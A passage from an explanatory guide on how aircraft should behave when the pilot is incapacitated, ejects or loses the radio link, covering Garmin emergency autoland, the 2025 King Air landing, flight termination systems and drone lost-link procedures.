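The next day the colonel apologised in public. The National Interest's *That Time Two U.S. F-15s Intercepted a Pilotless Russian MiG-23* (2019) quotes him as saying he would have stayed in the jet to the end if he had foreseen what would happen.

### What a deliberate hold needs

A deliberate hold should have a time limit. Holding for another minute is worthwhile only while

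r·B > c,

where r is the chance that the pilot recovers during that minute, B is the harm that a recovery would prevent, and c is the harm that the extra minute is expected to add. That harm may come from flying over a town, delaying medical help or using fuel needed for a landing. For a fighter pilot who has fainted in a turn, r is high for a short time and then falls. For one who is short of oxygen, it stays close to zero until the aircraft has descended, so the time limit should start when the aircraft reaches breathable air.

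Fuel also limits how long the aircraft can hold course. Suppose an aircraft has 900 kilograms of fuel left, burns 10 a minute and needs 500 to reach an airport and land with a reserve. It can hold course for at most (900 − 500) / 10 = 40 minutes. The aircraft has to keep recalculating this, because the airport may be getting farther away. It also has to allow for the descent, since a jet uses more fuel per kilometre in the denser air at low altitude. With such a reserve, the person who reached the controls of Helios 522 would have had two working engines and time to ask for help.

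The aircraft should also circle away from people, high enough to clear the terrain. The 90-degree turn in many emergency descents takes an aircraft off a busy route, but the new heading may cross populated areas. The aircraft can turn towards open country or water instead, and then circle there. At an indicated airspeed of 250 knots and an altitude of 15,000 feet, a turn with 25 degrees of bank has a radius of about 5.6 kilometres in still air, while an aircraft flying straight at that speed would cover about 575 kilometres in an hour. Circling leaves the same few people at risk for longer, so the designer has to choose the place carefully.

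Finally, the aircraft needs a procedure to follow if the pilot does not recover in time. The Cirrus sequence ends by holding 12,500 feet for as long as the pilot does not respond. This gives the pilot a better chance of waking, but if they never do, the aircraft flies on until it runs out of fuel. According to the British Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), the default emergency descent in Garmin's system turns the aircraft 90 degrees left and takes it to 15,000 feet, where emergency autoland begins if nobody has cancelled the descent. This leaves almost no time for recovery at that height, but the pilot can still wake during the flight to the airport and take over. Heading for an airport immediately is better than circling first, unless no suitable airport is within range.

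### Why an ejection changes the answer

After the pilot of a single-seat jet ejects, r is zero because nobody is left aboard to recover. Waiting then has no value in itself, and every extra minute adds risk for people below. The aircraft may also be damaged, since pilots seldom eject from one they believe can fly. Some pilots are wrong about this, and the MiG-23 and the South Carolina F-35B both flew on after their pilots ejected. But a designer cannot assume the aircraft is still flyable.

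An empty jet may need to keep flying for a short time to get clear of the pilot's parachute, leave the built-up area around an airfield or reach a place where it can come down safely. It should fly towards a chosen end point and stop holding course when it gets there. Auto GCAS may be unhelpful in an empty jet, because it could pull the aircraft up from open ground and send it on towards a town. The designer should decide whether an ejection switches it off.

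Turning a pilotless jet towards the sea is not enough either. The colonel's MiG took off beside the Baltic with full tanks. If it had turned north and kept flying at 850 kilometres an hour, it would have reached Sweden in about 15 minutes.

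## Land the aircraft automatically

When holding course is no longer useful, a runway is the safest place for an aircraft to come down with anyone still aboard. The 1999 Learjet accident inspired Garmin to build a system that finds a runway and lands on it. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the company began flight tests in 2014, made its first fully automatic landing in early 2016 and won its first approval in 2020. Its emergency autoland had no certified competitor in June 2026, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026).

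### From the button to a full stop

| Step | What the system does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control | Levels the wings and holds speed, or climbs if high ground is near | Motors on the flight controls and throttles, and a terrain database |
| Choosing an airport | Ranks the runways within reach | Databases of airports and approaches, weather by data link, and fuel readings |
| Flying there | Follows a route around high ground and storms, and circles if it is too high | Satellite navigation |
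| Approach | Lowers the flaps and landing gear, and follows a satellite-guided path to the runway | Flaps and gear that a computer can operate, with sensors to confirm their position |
| Touchdown | Raises the nose and closes the throttles | A radar altimeter |
| Stopping | Steers along the centreline, brakes and, on many types, shuts down the engines | A motor on the brakes, and satellite navigation |

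Older aircraft need new machinery before software can land them. According to the magazine Twin & Turbine, Garmin used one of its autopilot motors to work the throttles and brakes on the King Air, a twin-engined turboprop. The aircraft must also have hydraulic landing gear.

An aircraft needs to measure its height most precisely in the last 50 feet of a landing. According to FLYING magazine, Garmin first tried to measure this height using satellites alone, but had to add a radar altimeter, which times radio waves reflected from the ground. An aeroplane approaching at 100 knots down a three-degree slope sinks about 2.7 metres a second. If its measured height is wrong by five metres, it raises its nose nearly two seconds too early or too late.

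Crosswinds were another difficulty. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that pilots correct for them by intuition, which is hard to turn into software. In a 2023 demonstration at Appleton, Wisconsin, Twin & Turbine's reviewer watched a King Air lower its left wing into a light crosswind and move back towards the centreline just above the runway. The aircraft stopped ten minutes after the reviewer pressed the button. The system always lands firmly, as pilots do on a wet runway.

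### How it chooses an airport

The system considers airports within 200 nautical miles, or within range of the remaining fuel if that is less. Each must have a published satellite approach. The King Air version also requires a hard runway at least 4,000 feet long, preferably 100 feet wide. The system scores the candidates on factors such as wind, rain, terrain and fuel, weights the scores and picks the best runway. If the rain there later exceeds a set limit, it picks another. Low cloud does not rule an airport out, because the system does not need to see the runway.

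The automatic landing system is more likely to select an airport with a control tower, where controllers can hold back other traffic. According to the British Civil Aviation Authority, it is unlikely to select a government airfield or an airport that handles more than 15 million passengers a year.

Over an ocean, there may be no suitable airport within range. *Emergency Autoland* (Franklin, 2021), an article published by the European regulator EASA, explains that the aircraft then flies straight and level while it keeps searching for one.

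### Home base or the nearest runway

The nearest runway is not always the quickest to reach, because the aircraft also has to lose height. If it is at height h above the airport, descends at rate r and flies at speed V, it covers a distance of

d = V·h / r

on the way down. At 250 knots, descending from 25,000 feet at 1,500 feet a minute, that is about 69 nautical miles, which takes nearly 17 minutes. An airport 20 miles away is no quicker, because the aircraft would have to circle above it. The designer can therefore rank everything inside that distance by other qualities, such as a long runway or a hospital nearby. A home base 200 miles away would take 48 minutes, about half an hour longer, and a pilot who has had a stroke may not be able to spare that half hour.

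A base has advantages that matter more for a military aircraft, because its fire crews know the type and its weapons, and its guards can protect anything secret on board. If an air force bought Garmin's software unchanged, the software would probably rank the air force's own bases near the bottom of its list of places to land. But many bases are beside towns, and an aircraft that lands automatically stays on the runway after it stops. If the base has only one runway, other jets short of fuel may have nowhere to land.

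An aircraft with people aboard should go to the place with medical help where it can land soonest, and should return to base only if that takes little or no longer. The designer can send an empty aircraft farther, to a military runway with few people under the approach, because nobody aboard needs a doctor.

### Closed runways and other traffic

The FAA's 2020 notice warned controllers that the system does not account for closed runways, equipment on the runway or construction. The notice expired at the end of that year, but the FAA moved its contents into the standing order for controllers. An online copy of the order's paragraph *10-2-15. Emergency Airport Recommendation* includes the same warning.

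The Civil Aviation Authority reported in October 2024 that recent versions of the software read digital notices about airports and reject any airport that a notice unambiguously lists as closed. Some aircraft still fly with older versions, which may choose an airport with a closed runway. Notices do not cover sudden obstructions, such as a lorry that has just broken down on the runway. The system cannot abandon a landing and try again, even if the runway is blocked, and controllers cannot redirect it, so they have to clear the runway.

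Emergency autoland doesn't detect other aircraft. Airliners and many business aircraft carry TCAS, a device that warns of an approaching aircraft and instructs the pilot to climb or descend. When both aircraft have it, the devices coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends. An aircraft under emergency autoland does not follow the TCAS instruction, so the other crew's instruction may suddenly reverse. The aircraft under autoland may also cross restricted areas and national borders, and land against the flow of traffic.

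### Ice, failed engines and blocked controls

Whether the system can switch on the de-icing equipment depends on the aircraft type. The King Air's version does so when it predicts ice.

Satellite navigation is a more serious dependency. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, an aircraft that loses the signal flies straight ahead without trying to land until coverage returns. This default should also be examined, because jamming can last for hours and the straight line may lead over a city or out to sea. A designer could instead have the aircraft use gyroscopes and an altimeter to circle at a height that clears all nearby terrain.

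If an engine fails on the twin-engined King Air, Garmin's equipment leaves that engine's throttle where it is, controls speed with the other engine and limits bank towards the failed engine to 10 degrees. In the Appleton demonstration, a pilot tried the bank limit with one throttle at idle, but the aircraft then landed itself using both engines. Neither that demonstration nor the one FLYING describes shows that the King Air can land itself on one engine. Franklin warns that autoland may not work with mechanical trouble, empty tanks or controls that cannot move freely.

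Front-seat occupants must keep their hands and feet clear of the controls, especially the rudder pedals, but an unconscious pilot cannot move a foot that has slid against a pedal. A passenger may be able to pull the pilot back. Otherwise, the motors must be strong enough to overcome a limp leg but weak enough for a healthy pilot to resist. A reviewer should ask for a test with a weighted dummy slumped in the seat.

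### The King Air landing of 20 December 2025

Autoland's first complete emergency landing took place with two pilots aboard, neither of them incapacitated. Buffalo River Aviation was moving a King Air B200, built in 1984 and retrofitted with autoland ten months earlier, from Aspen, Colorado, without passengers. The aircraft lost cabin pressure in the climb. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the emergency descent mode and then autoland engaged automatically.

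The system chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* transcribes one of the system's radio messages, which reported "pilot incapacitation" and a position two miles south of the airport, with 19 minutes to landing. If the transcript is right, the aircraft was almost over the airport and presumably had to descend a long way. No one was hurt in the landing, and the aircraft flew to Oklahoma City the next day.

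The company's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said the pilots had chosen to leave the system on. They were in cloud and ice above mountains, did not know why the pressure had failed, and could not use part of the system without the rest. They were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

These were good reasons for wanting help, but the system was a poor fit for a conscious crew. In a recording quoted by The Air Current, one of the pilots says they could talk only on the emergency frequency. To use another, they would have had to cancel the automatic landing. This may explain why the FAA said the aircraft had lost communication with air traffic control. The flight manual also restricts autoland to emergencies caused by incapacitation, but the company relied on a rule that lets a captain deviate from any other rule as far as an emergency requires. The manual does not mention that the system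 cannot abandon a landing, which pilots need to know before they agree to supervise one.

Ryan reports in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* that the FAA confirmed it was investigating. Most of what the public knows about the flight comes from the operator and Garmin, which both have an interest in how the flight is perceived.

Garmin called this the first use of Autoland "from start-to-finish in an actual emergency". In October 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) still reported only one recorded real-world activation.

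### What one success is worth as evidence

The Colorado landing is good evidence that the whole sequence can work outside a test programme, on an old aircraft with retrofitted equipment and in bad weather. It is weak evidence of how often the sequence will work, because even a system that failed half the time would have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding on its first attempt. Being 95 per cent confident that at least nine landings in ten succeed would require 29 successes without a failure. If each landing had a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of 29 in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or just under 5 per cent. The same confidence in a success rate of at least 99 in 100 would require 299 successes without a failure.

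Real emergencies are too rare to provide that many cases. If 2,500 aircraft each fly 200 hours a year, and a pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million hours, the fleet will have one such case every two years. Collecting 29 cases would take nearly 60 years.

The evidence therefore has to come mainly from tests, which are hard to run on an aircraft already in service. Anglisano points out in *Colorado Autoland* that workshops that install the system cannot test it fully before returning the aircraft, because a real activation creates an emergency. However, the King Air at Appleton landed in a demonstration mode. A similar mode for installers and pilot training would remove much of this problem, provided nobody could leave it on by accident.

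Garmin also certified the system to a lower standard of reliability than the automatic landing equipment on airliners. Designers of airliners aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and they build two or three copies of important parts into the landing systems. Straub told The Air Current that this standard would have put autoland out of reach for much of the small-aircraft market. He declined to say which requirements the regulators had relaxed.

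The reasoning is sound for a pilot who flies alone. Suppose that autoland fails in one emergency out of 100, and that an emergency occurs once in a million hours. The combined rate is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸,

or one failed landing in 100 million hours. Without autoland, nearly every one of those emergencies might end in a crash, so even a system that failed one time in ten would save most of the people aboard.

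A system that fails once in 100 landings would make healthy pilots less safe, because a capable crew lands safely far more than 99 times in 100, even with a pressure failure. The difference is smaller in cloud and ice over the Rockies, and the pilots could still take over if they noticed a fault in time. Straub said Garmin was learning from the event. Garmin should either test the system to a standard that suits conscious crews or give them a version they can supervise properly, with radios that keep working and a manual that states the system's limits.

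### Which aircraft have it, and which may follow

By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models had Garmin's system (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*). Nearly 250 of them received it as a retrofit. In 2023, the King Air equipment cost about $33,000 for autoland and $45,000 for the automatic throttle it needs, plus about 300 hours of labour. An aircraft without the right screens and computers needed at least another $410,000 of work first.

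The system began on single-engined turboprops costing several million dollars and reached piston aircraft in 2025, on the Cirrus SR series. Four more models gained approval in 2026:

- the HondaJet Elite II, the first twin-engined jet to have it;
- the Embraer Phenom 300EV, another twin-engined jet;
- the Pilatus PC-12 Pro;
- the Epic E1000 AX, a single-engined turboprop with several activation buttons in the cabin, as Ryan (2026), in *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*, reports.

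Garmin expects approval for three Cessna Citation jets and the Beechcraft Denali turboprop in 2027.

None of those aircraft is an airliner. Airliners have landed automatically in regular service since June 1965, when a British European Airways Trident did so at London on a flight from Paris. But their pilots choose the airport and set up the approach, which emergency autoland does itself. Garmin says most of the demand for the system is in small aircraft with one pilot.

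Skyryse announced its system for helicopters in March 2026 but gave no date for its entry into service. In 2025, a Robinson R66 helicopter that the company had retrofitted landed automatically in autorotation, a descent without engine power. A helicopter can land in many places that no database lists, so an automatic system may need to find a clearing and check it for wires and people. Skyryse plans to use onboard sensors to guide the helicopter to a landing place.

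### Could a fighter land itself after an ejection?

A fighter can land with nobody aboard. The US Air Force flies retired F-16s as pilotless targets and lands the ones that survive. But those aircraft are in working order when they take off, and an aircraft whose pilot has just ejected may not be. Garmin's safety case is based on the assumption that the pilot can no longer fly but the aircraft still works, whereas after an ejection it is more likely that the aircraft has failed.

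The change in balance is the easiest difficulty to deal with. When a mass m leaves from a distance a ahead of the centre of gravity of an aircraft of total mass M, the centre of gravity moves back by

m·a / (M − m).

When a pilot and seat weighing 200 kilograms eject from five metres ahead of a 12,000-kilogram jet's centre of gravity, that centre moves back about eight centimetres. A shift of this kind raised the MiG-23's nose in 1989. Flight-control computers can normally correct for it with the tail, provided the designers have checked extreme cases, such as a jet whose remaining fuel is mostly at the back.

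Losing the canopy adds drag and lets wind and rain into the cockpit. Engineers can measure the drag in a wind tunnel and allow for it in the approach speed and the fuel calculation. They also have to keep everything the landing depends on out of the cockpit, where the seat's rockets or the weather could damage it.

The fault that made the pilot eject is harder to plan for. A jet with a dead engine or jammed controls will not reach a runway, and one that is on fire should not approach an airfield full of people. The jets that could land are mostly those whose pilots misjudged the fault, or whose fault cleared after the pilot ejected. The aircraft would have to check whether it can land safely before it flies near anyone.

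The jet could test whether it is fit to land by running the check that pilots make after damage. Over open country, at a safe height, it would lower its gear and flaps, slow to landing speed and test whether it still responds properly. It would also check its engine, fuel and position. If it passed, it could fly to a runway that the mission planners had chosen before take-off, with few people under the approach and a cable to catch the jet's hook. If it failed, it would stay away from airfields. Since nobody aboard would benefit from the landing, the designer can set strict limits for passing the check. If the landing succeeds, the air force gets its jet back, and nobody has to find, guard or clean up a wreck.

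The F-35B over South Carolina might have passed most of these checks, because its engine and flight controls were working. Its damaged navigation might not have been accurate enough, because a landing needs guidance accurate to a few metres. The MiG-23 should have failed, because its engine had faltered twice within a minute. Any sensible limit would have kept it from approaching an airfield, although the engine then ran for another hour.

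## End the flight on purpose by ditching, parachute or termination

For a jet that fails its landing check, ending the flight early is safer than prolonging it if nobody is aboard, no safe landing is possible and the jet can reach an area with no people. If somebody is aboard, only a parachute or a gentle landing on water gives them a reasonable chance of surviving.

### What each method leaves behind

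| Method | How the flight ends | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Steering to water or a set crash area | The aircraft flies there and descends under control | One wreck in a known place, or floating fuel and a wreck on the seabed |
| Stopping the engine | The aircraft glides, perhaps for many miles | A wreck whose position depends on height and wind |
| Commanding a dive or spin | The control surfaces move so that the aircraft can no longer glide | A compact but badly broken wreck, with a fire if fuel remains |
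| Whole-aircraft parachute | The aircraft sinks slowly and drifts with the wind | A largely intact aircraft, with its fuel, weapons and secrets |
| Destruct charge | Explosives break up the aircraft or burst its tanks | Pieces over a wide area, possibly with unexploded material among them |

Designers can combine these methods. In 1999, a Global Hawk, a large American reconnaissance drone, received a termination command. It shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its control surfaces for a spiral, according to Thompson's *The Pentagon Capers*. It also dumped all its fuel from the wingtips and crashed without a fire, according to NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system* (1999). Dumping fuel takes time and spreads the pollution, but a fire in dry forest could do more damage than the crash.

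Erasing data does not protect secrets in the aircraft's shape or materials. A steep dive destroys more of the aircraft than a parachute descent does, and deep water makes the wreck harder for anyone to reach, including its owner. Weapons should stay unarmed all the way down, but they can still explode in a fire, so the last distress message should list what the aircraft is carrying.

A test range can clear people from its crash area before a flight. For other flights, planners need to choose crash areas along the route in advance, away from homes, shipping lanes and drinking water. Many small boats do not broadcast their positions, so a patch of sea that looks empty on a screen may have boats in it.

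An aircraft carrying people over the ocean should ditch while its engine still works rather than fly on until the tanks are empty, because with power it can control where and how fast it touches down.

### How early to decide

Without power, an aircraft can glide a distance of roughly

d = G·h,

where h is the height it can use and G its glide ratio, the distance it travels for each unit of height lost. Suppose that an empty jet is at 20,000 feet, or 3.3 nautical miles, with a glide ratio of 8. In still air it can glide 26 nautical miles.

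If the crash area is behind the jet, turning around in a gentle bank uses about 5,000 feet. The jet should also arrive with 3,000 feet to spare so that it ends up well inside the boundary. The remaining 12,000 feet let it glide 16 nautical miles, or 13 if it glides at 250 knots into a 50-knot headwind.

With the same wind behind it, the jet flies out at 300 knots, or five nautical miles a minute, so it passes the point of no return about two and a half minutes after leaving the crash area. It could return from farther away with the engine running, but if its default is to wait for the engine to stop before turning back, it can only glide.

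At low altitude, there are only seconds to choose how to end the flight. In August 2025, the engine of a Cirrus SR22 failed about 3,000 feet above the ground in Colorado. At a glide ratio of 9, an aircraft can travel 4.4 nautical miles from that height. According to the Cirrus Owners and Pilots Association's *CAPS Event #177*, no suitable airport was within range, and the pilots opened the aircraft's parachute.

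### Whole-aircraft parachutes

In the Cirrus system, a rocket pulls out a parachute attached to the airframe. Forward speed falls to zero in eight seconds, according to the Cirrus Owners and Pilots Association's *Cirrus Airframe Parachute System (CAPS)*. The association reports no deaths when pilots opened the parachute more than 1,000 feet above the ground and below 200 knots. Twombly reports that the system had saved 269 people in 132 deployments by the end of 2024.

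The Cirrus SR22 Pilot Operating Handbook gives an expected descent rate under the parachute of less than 1,700 feet a minute and compares the impact to a drop from about 13 feet. At that rate, each kilogram of the aircraft hits the ground with about a thousandth of the energy it would have at 550 knots, the approximate speed of the F-35B that crashed in South Carolina. But the parachute gives no control over where the aircraft lands. In a 20-knot wind, an aircraft that opens it at 2,000 feet drifts about 730 metres, and one that opens it at 20,000 feet drifts about 7.3 kilometres. An empty aircraft should therefore descend over its crash area before opening the parachute.

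The wind can also drag the aircraft after it lands. In 1974, the parachute on a remotely piloted model of the F-15 fighter failed to release, and the wind pulled the model nearly a quarter of a mile across the desert (Merlin, 2013, *Crash Course*).

That model weighed 2,500 pounds and had a main parachute 79 feet across. A 12,000-kilogram fighter is more than ten times as heavy, so to descend at the same speed it would need a canopy with more than ten times the area, or over 250 feet across. Speed would be another problem, since the pilot in South Carolina ejected at 243 knots. A parachute is a good choice for light aircraft and small drones but a poor one for an empty fighter. The NTSB's *On-Scene Hazards of Ballistic Parachute Recovery Systems* warns that if the parachute never opens, its unfired rocket can injure rescuers at the wreck.

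### How a test range ends a flight

The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) sets common rules for American test ranges, covering missiles, space rockets, drones and retired fighters flown as targets. For aircraft, it suggests that moving the control surfaces to end controlled flight may be better than using explosives. The aircraft must then be unable to glide or, if it is a helicopter, to descend on a freely turning rotor.

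The termination system has to work when everything else on the aircraft has failed, so it needs its own power and its own radio link. It must receive an arm command before it will accept a terminate command, and termination cannot be reversed. The standard requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 with 95 per cent confidence. Proving that by trials alone would take nearly 3,000 successes in a row, so the ranges instead accept systems that follow the standard's design and testing rules.

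A range officer cannot wait until the aircraft reaches the edge of the safe area, because the wreckage will keep moving. The command has to come at least

V(t₁ + t₂) + x

before the edge, where V is the aircraft's speed, t₁ the time the officer takes to decide, t₂ the delay in the equipment and x the farthest that debris can travel. Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* puts the time for a decision about a rocket at 2.5 seconds. Most ranges accept an equipment delay of up to a quarter of a second. At 250 metres per second, those two delays use up about 690 metres.

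Debris adds much more distance. Ignoring air resistance, a heavy piece falling from 6,000 metres takes about 35 seconds to land and travels 8.7 kilometres forward. The officer must therefore act about 9.4 kilometres from the edge. A light panel soon loses its forward speed, but if it falls at 50 metres per second in a wind of 25 metres per second, it drifts three kilometres downwind. The standard requires the range to assume the worst wind.

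The termination link can also fail, and an aircraft out of radio contact could then fly towards a town with nobody able to stop it. Ranges therefore require the system to end the flight automatically if the receiver stops detecting a steady tone or regular message for longer than a set time. A similar circuit ends the flight if the battery voltage falls too low, while there is still enough power to do so. Engineers can connect two receivers so that neither acts while the other still detects the signal, which prevents one faulty receiver from destroying the aircraft.

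This arrangement depends on ground transmitters that cover the whole flight. An ordinary fighter does not have that coverage, so its onboard termination system would have to determine when to end the flight from the aircraft's own position. The standard requires at least two independent tracking sources for such a system, and the F-35B in South Carolina had already lost two navigation aids.

### When the command is false

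A Global Hawk that was working normally crashed in 1999 because a team at another range tested its own termination signal. The drone was flying from Edwards Air Force Base in California, and the manufacturer said the team was more than 250 kilometres (140 nautical miles) away, Norris reported. The drone responded to the signal by rolling onto its back and diving into the desert. It fell inside a restricted area and hurt nobody, but it had cost $45 million.

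FlightGlobal reported that the two ranges had not coordinated their frequencies, because the rules required this only within a single training area. That rule was inadequate because high-flying aircraft can pick up distant transmitters. Over flat ground, an aircraft at a height of h feet can receive signals from up to about 1.23√h nautical miles away, so anything above about 13,000 feet can receive signals from a transmitter 140 nautical miles away.

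Requiring separate arm and destruct commands did not help either, because the drone received both from the wrong range. NASA's *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile* (2001) records another false termination, which destroyed a missile about 55 seconds into its flight. The two losses led to work on an encrypted link, which engineers demonstrated by deliberately terminating an air-to-air missile (Tow and Arce, *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, 2008). Encryption lets a receiver reject commands meant for another aircraft if each aircraft has its own key, but it does not prevent an authorised officer from sending the command by mistake.

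### Interlocks and the empty seat

A 2023 NASA technical bulletin warns against moving termination units unchanged from uncrewed rockets to crewed ones. The units' designers concentrated on making sure that the charge fires when it should, but on a crewed rocket, a false firing could kill the crew by destroying the vehicle before they could escape.

Duplicating the equipment makes false firings more likely. Suppose two independent units each have a one-in-1,000 chance per flight of missing a real command and the same chance of firing by mistake. If either unit can end the flight, the chance that both miss a real command is one in a million, but the chance of a false firing doubles to about one in 500.

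The protection has to be inside each unit. NASA requires that no two failures together can set off the charge, which in practice means at least three barriers in series. If each barrier fails once in 1,000 flights, all three fail on the same flight once in a billion flights. This is true only if the failures are independent and somebody notices the first one. NASA therefore wants the barriers monitored in flight and the system armed only when firing is imminent.

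For a crewed fighter, the most important safeguard is proof that the crew has ejected. The termination circuit should have no power until several separate signals show that every seat has left the aircraft, for example a switch on the seat rails, the parting of the pilot's oxygen connection and the loss of the canopy. The departing seat should actively generate at least one of these signals, because a fire that burns through the cockpit wiring could cut off several sensors at once and falsely indicate an ejection. The system also needs proof that the aircraft is flying, or a mechanic who removes the seat in a hangar could arm it.

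A pilot who has left the aircraft may still be in danger from it. The test-range standard provides for a delay between stopping the engines and terminating the flight so that a crew can escape. A similar delay keeps an empty jet clear of its pilot's parachute. At 243 knots, a jet flying straight for one minute travels 7.5 kilometres from the pilot.

If these signals disagree, the system should do nothing. Test ranges take the opposite approach and end the flight when contact is lost. An empty jet that fails to terminate may still crash harmlessly, but a false termination could kill a pilot who is flying normally. Airliners and private aircraft have no ejection signal, and seat sensors would miss a passenger lying on the floor, so these aircraft should not carry an automatic system that destroys them or forces them into a dive.

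### Shooting the aircraft down

If an aircraft has no built-in way to end its flight, a fighter may have to shoot it down. On 13 September 2009, ground controllers lost control of an armed MQ-9 Reaper drone over Afghanistan. It was heading for Tajikistan, and repeated attempts to regain control failed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010). An F-15E attacked it with a Sidewinder missile. Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* calls this the first time a human pilot had to shoot down an errant drone. The drone hit a mountainside, and the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* mentions no reports of civilian injuries.

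Interception worked there because a fighter was close enough and the land below was remote. Over Belgium in 1989, the F-15s escorting the empty MiG-23 never fired, and the MiG crashed and killed a man on the ground. Over South Carolina, controllers at Charleston lost the F-35B's radar echo less than six minutes after the ejection, so a fighter would have had little time to find the jet.

The law also limits interception. In January 2003 an armed man in a stolen light aircraft circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed once the authorities had met his demands. That incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Germany to pass a law in 2005 that let its armed forces shoot down an aircraft if someone meant to use it to kill people. Six frequent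 flyers challenged it.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the shoot-down provision void. The court held that killing innocent passengers and crew to save others treats them as mere objects and violates their rights to life and human dignity. It rejected the argument that such people are doomed anyway, because a life has the same protection however little of it remains, and because officials on the ground can rarely be sure that rescue is impossible.

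The court saw no such objection to shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one carrying only the attackers. But it struck down the provision for these cases too, because the federal parliament had no power to pass it. As the court then read the constitution, the armed forces could not use military weapons in a disaster of this kind. The court also noted that falling debris can kill people on the ground, whom the state must also protect.

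The judgment does not settle whether German forces could shoot down an empty jet that flies on after its pilot ejects, because such a jet is not an attack. It does show that proof that no one is aboard matters legally as well as technically. Its reasoning about innocent people applies at least as strongly when they are unconscious. On Helios Flight 522, someone reached the controls more than two and a half hours after take-off, when observers might reasonably have given up on everyone aboard.

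## Set the lost-link behaviour of remotely piloted aircraft

Radio links fail far more often than pilots eject or faint, so designers of remotely piloted aircraft have had to specify what the aircraft does by default when its link is lost. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on unmanned systems, says in Stars and Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US* that losing a link is not unusual and that designers allow for it. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* reports that drones at one base in the Middle East in 2017 often interfered with each other's links even though their frequencies were properly spaced.

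The FAA's *N 8900.227* (2013), a notice on approving unmanned flights, points out that these aircraft have nobody aboard to look out for other aircraft, which makes the link even more important. Once the link fails, the pilot cannot send new instructions, so crews load the aircraft's response before take-off and update it during the flight.

### Which half of the link has failed

The uplink carries commands to the aircraft, and the downlink carries its position and condition back to the pilot. An aircraft can detect that commands have stopped arriving, but it cannot detect when its reports fail to reach the pilot. If only the downlink fails, the aircraft continues to carry out commands from a pilot who can no longer monitor it.

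Under the emergency checklist for the MQ-9 Reaper, the crew deal with this by switching off the uplink too. The aircraft then detects a lost link and starts its stored response. This is a sensible use of a default behaviour, provided the crew know what that response is.

### A typical sequence

Aircraft differ, and some skip steps, but a full sequence runs like this:

1. The aircraft detects that valid commands have stopped arriving.
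2. It waits, in case the link comes back by itself.
3. It changes its transponder code to 7400.
4. It climbs or turns to regain the link.
5. It loiters at a set place and height.
6. It flies a stored route towards a landing place.
7. It lands automatically or, if it cannot, ends the flight at a chosen point.

The waiting time decides how often the rest of the sequence starts. Suppose that the link breaks n times an hour and that the length of a break follows an exponential distribution with mean τ, so that long breaks are much rarer than short ones. The number of breaks an hour that outlast a waiting time T is

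n·e^(−T/τ).

If the link breaks four times an hour for an average of five seconds, a ten-second wait would start the sequence about once every two hours, and a 30-second wait about once every 100 hours. In the extra 20 seconds, an aircraft flying at 100 metres a second would travel two kilometres uncontrolled, which matters little in open sky. On final approach, an aircraft sinking at 2.7 metres a second would descend 81 metres during a 30-second wait, so the designer needs a separate rule for landing. Waiting also does not help if the radio has failed permanently.

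Climbing helps when the ground station is below the horizon. Over flat ground, climbing from 5,000 to 12,000 feet extends the range of a direct radio link from about 87 to 135 nautical miles. Turning helps when the aircraft's own body blocks the aerial. Neither helps much against a strong jammer nearby, and a climb may take the aircraft through other traffic.

Loitering gives technicians time to repair a ground station or find another. The aircraft has to stop loitering while it still has enough fuel for the whole stored route, including any detours.

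### What controllers need to know beforehand

The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, a paragraph for American controllers, lists the minimum contents of a lost-link procedure: the aircraft's route, the points where it will circle, its altitudes, how people will communicate, and where it will end the flight if nobody can recover it. Controllers must have these details, in their simplest form, at the positions that handle the aircraft.

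CANSO describes how the FAA changed its systems so that transponder code 7400 produces an alert on the controller's display. But the controller must then find the right procedure, and procedures differ between aircraft and operations. If three unmanned aircraft are in the same airspace, the controller may have to look up three procedures.

Common procedures would reduce that work. *Guidance Material* (2023), from the American aviation standards body RTCA, advises on what the aircraft, the controllers and the remote pilot should each do when an unmanned aircraft on an instrument flight plan loses its link. The first few minutes are the most useful to standardise, because the controller has had no time to read anything. A reasonable target is for the aircraft to fly straight for six minutes and for the controller to receive its route within the first two. At 200 knots the aircraft would cover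 20 nautical miles in six minutes, so the designer has to check that a straight path of that length is clear of high ground and borders.

### The rules in late 2026

American rules still rely heavily on individual approvals. Flights by large unmanned aircraft require these approvals, notices to other pilots and sometimes a chase plane or separate airspace, according to the FAA's manual for pilots, the *AIM* (2023). A broader rule, Part 108, would cover drones flying beyond their operators' sight, but it was still under federal review on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

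Two FAA texts differ on when the flight must end. The agency's 2016 notice requires flight termination if nobody can establish a positive link. The controllers' paragraph calls for planned termination points in case recovery is not feasible. The second wording is better because an aircraft that has lost its link may still be able to land itself on an empty runway. A designer should ask the FAA which requirement applies before programming either.

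European Union product rules require most classes of small drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link. If that fails, the drone must end its flight in a way that reduces the effect on other people. For riskier flights, the operator must assess the danger and obtain an authorisation. The assessment should cover where the aircraft could go without a link.

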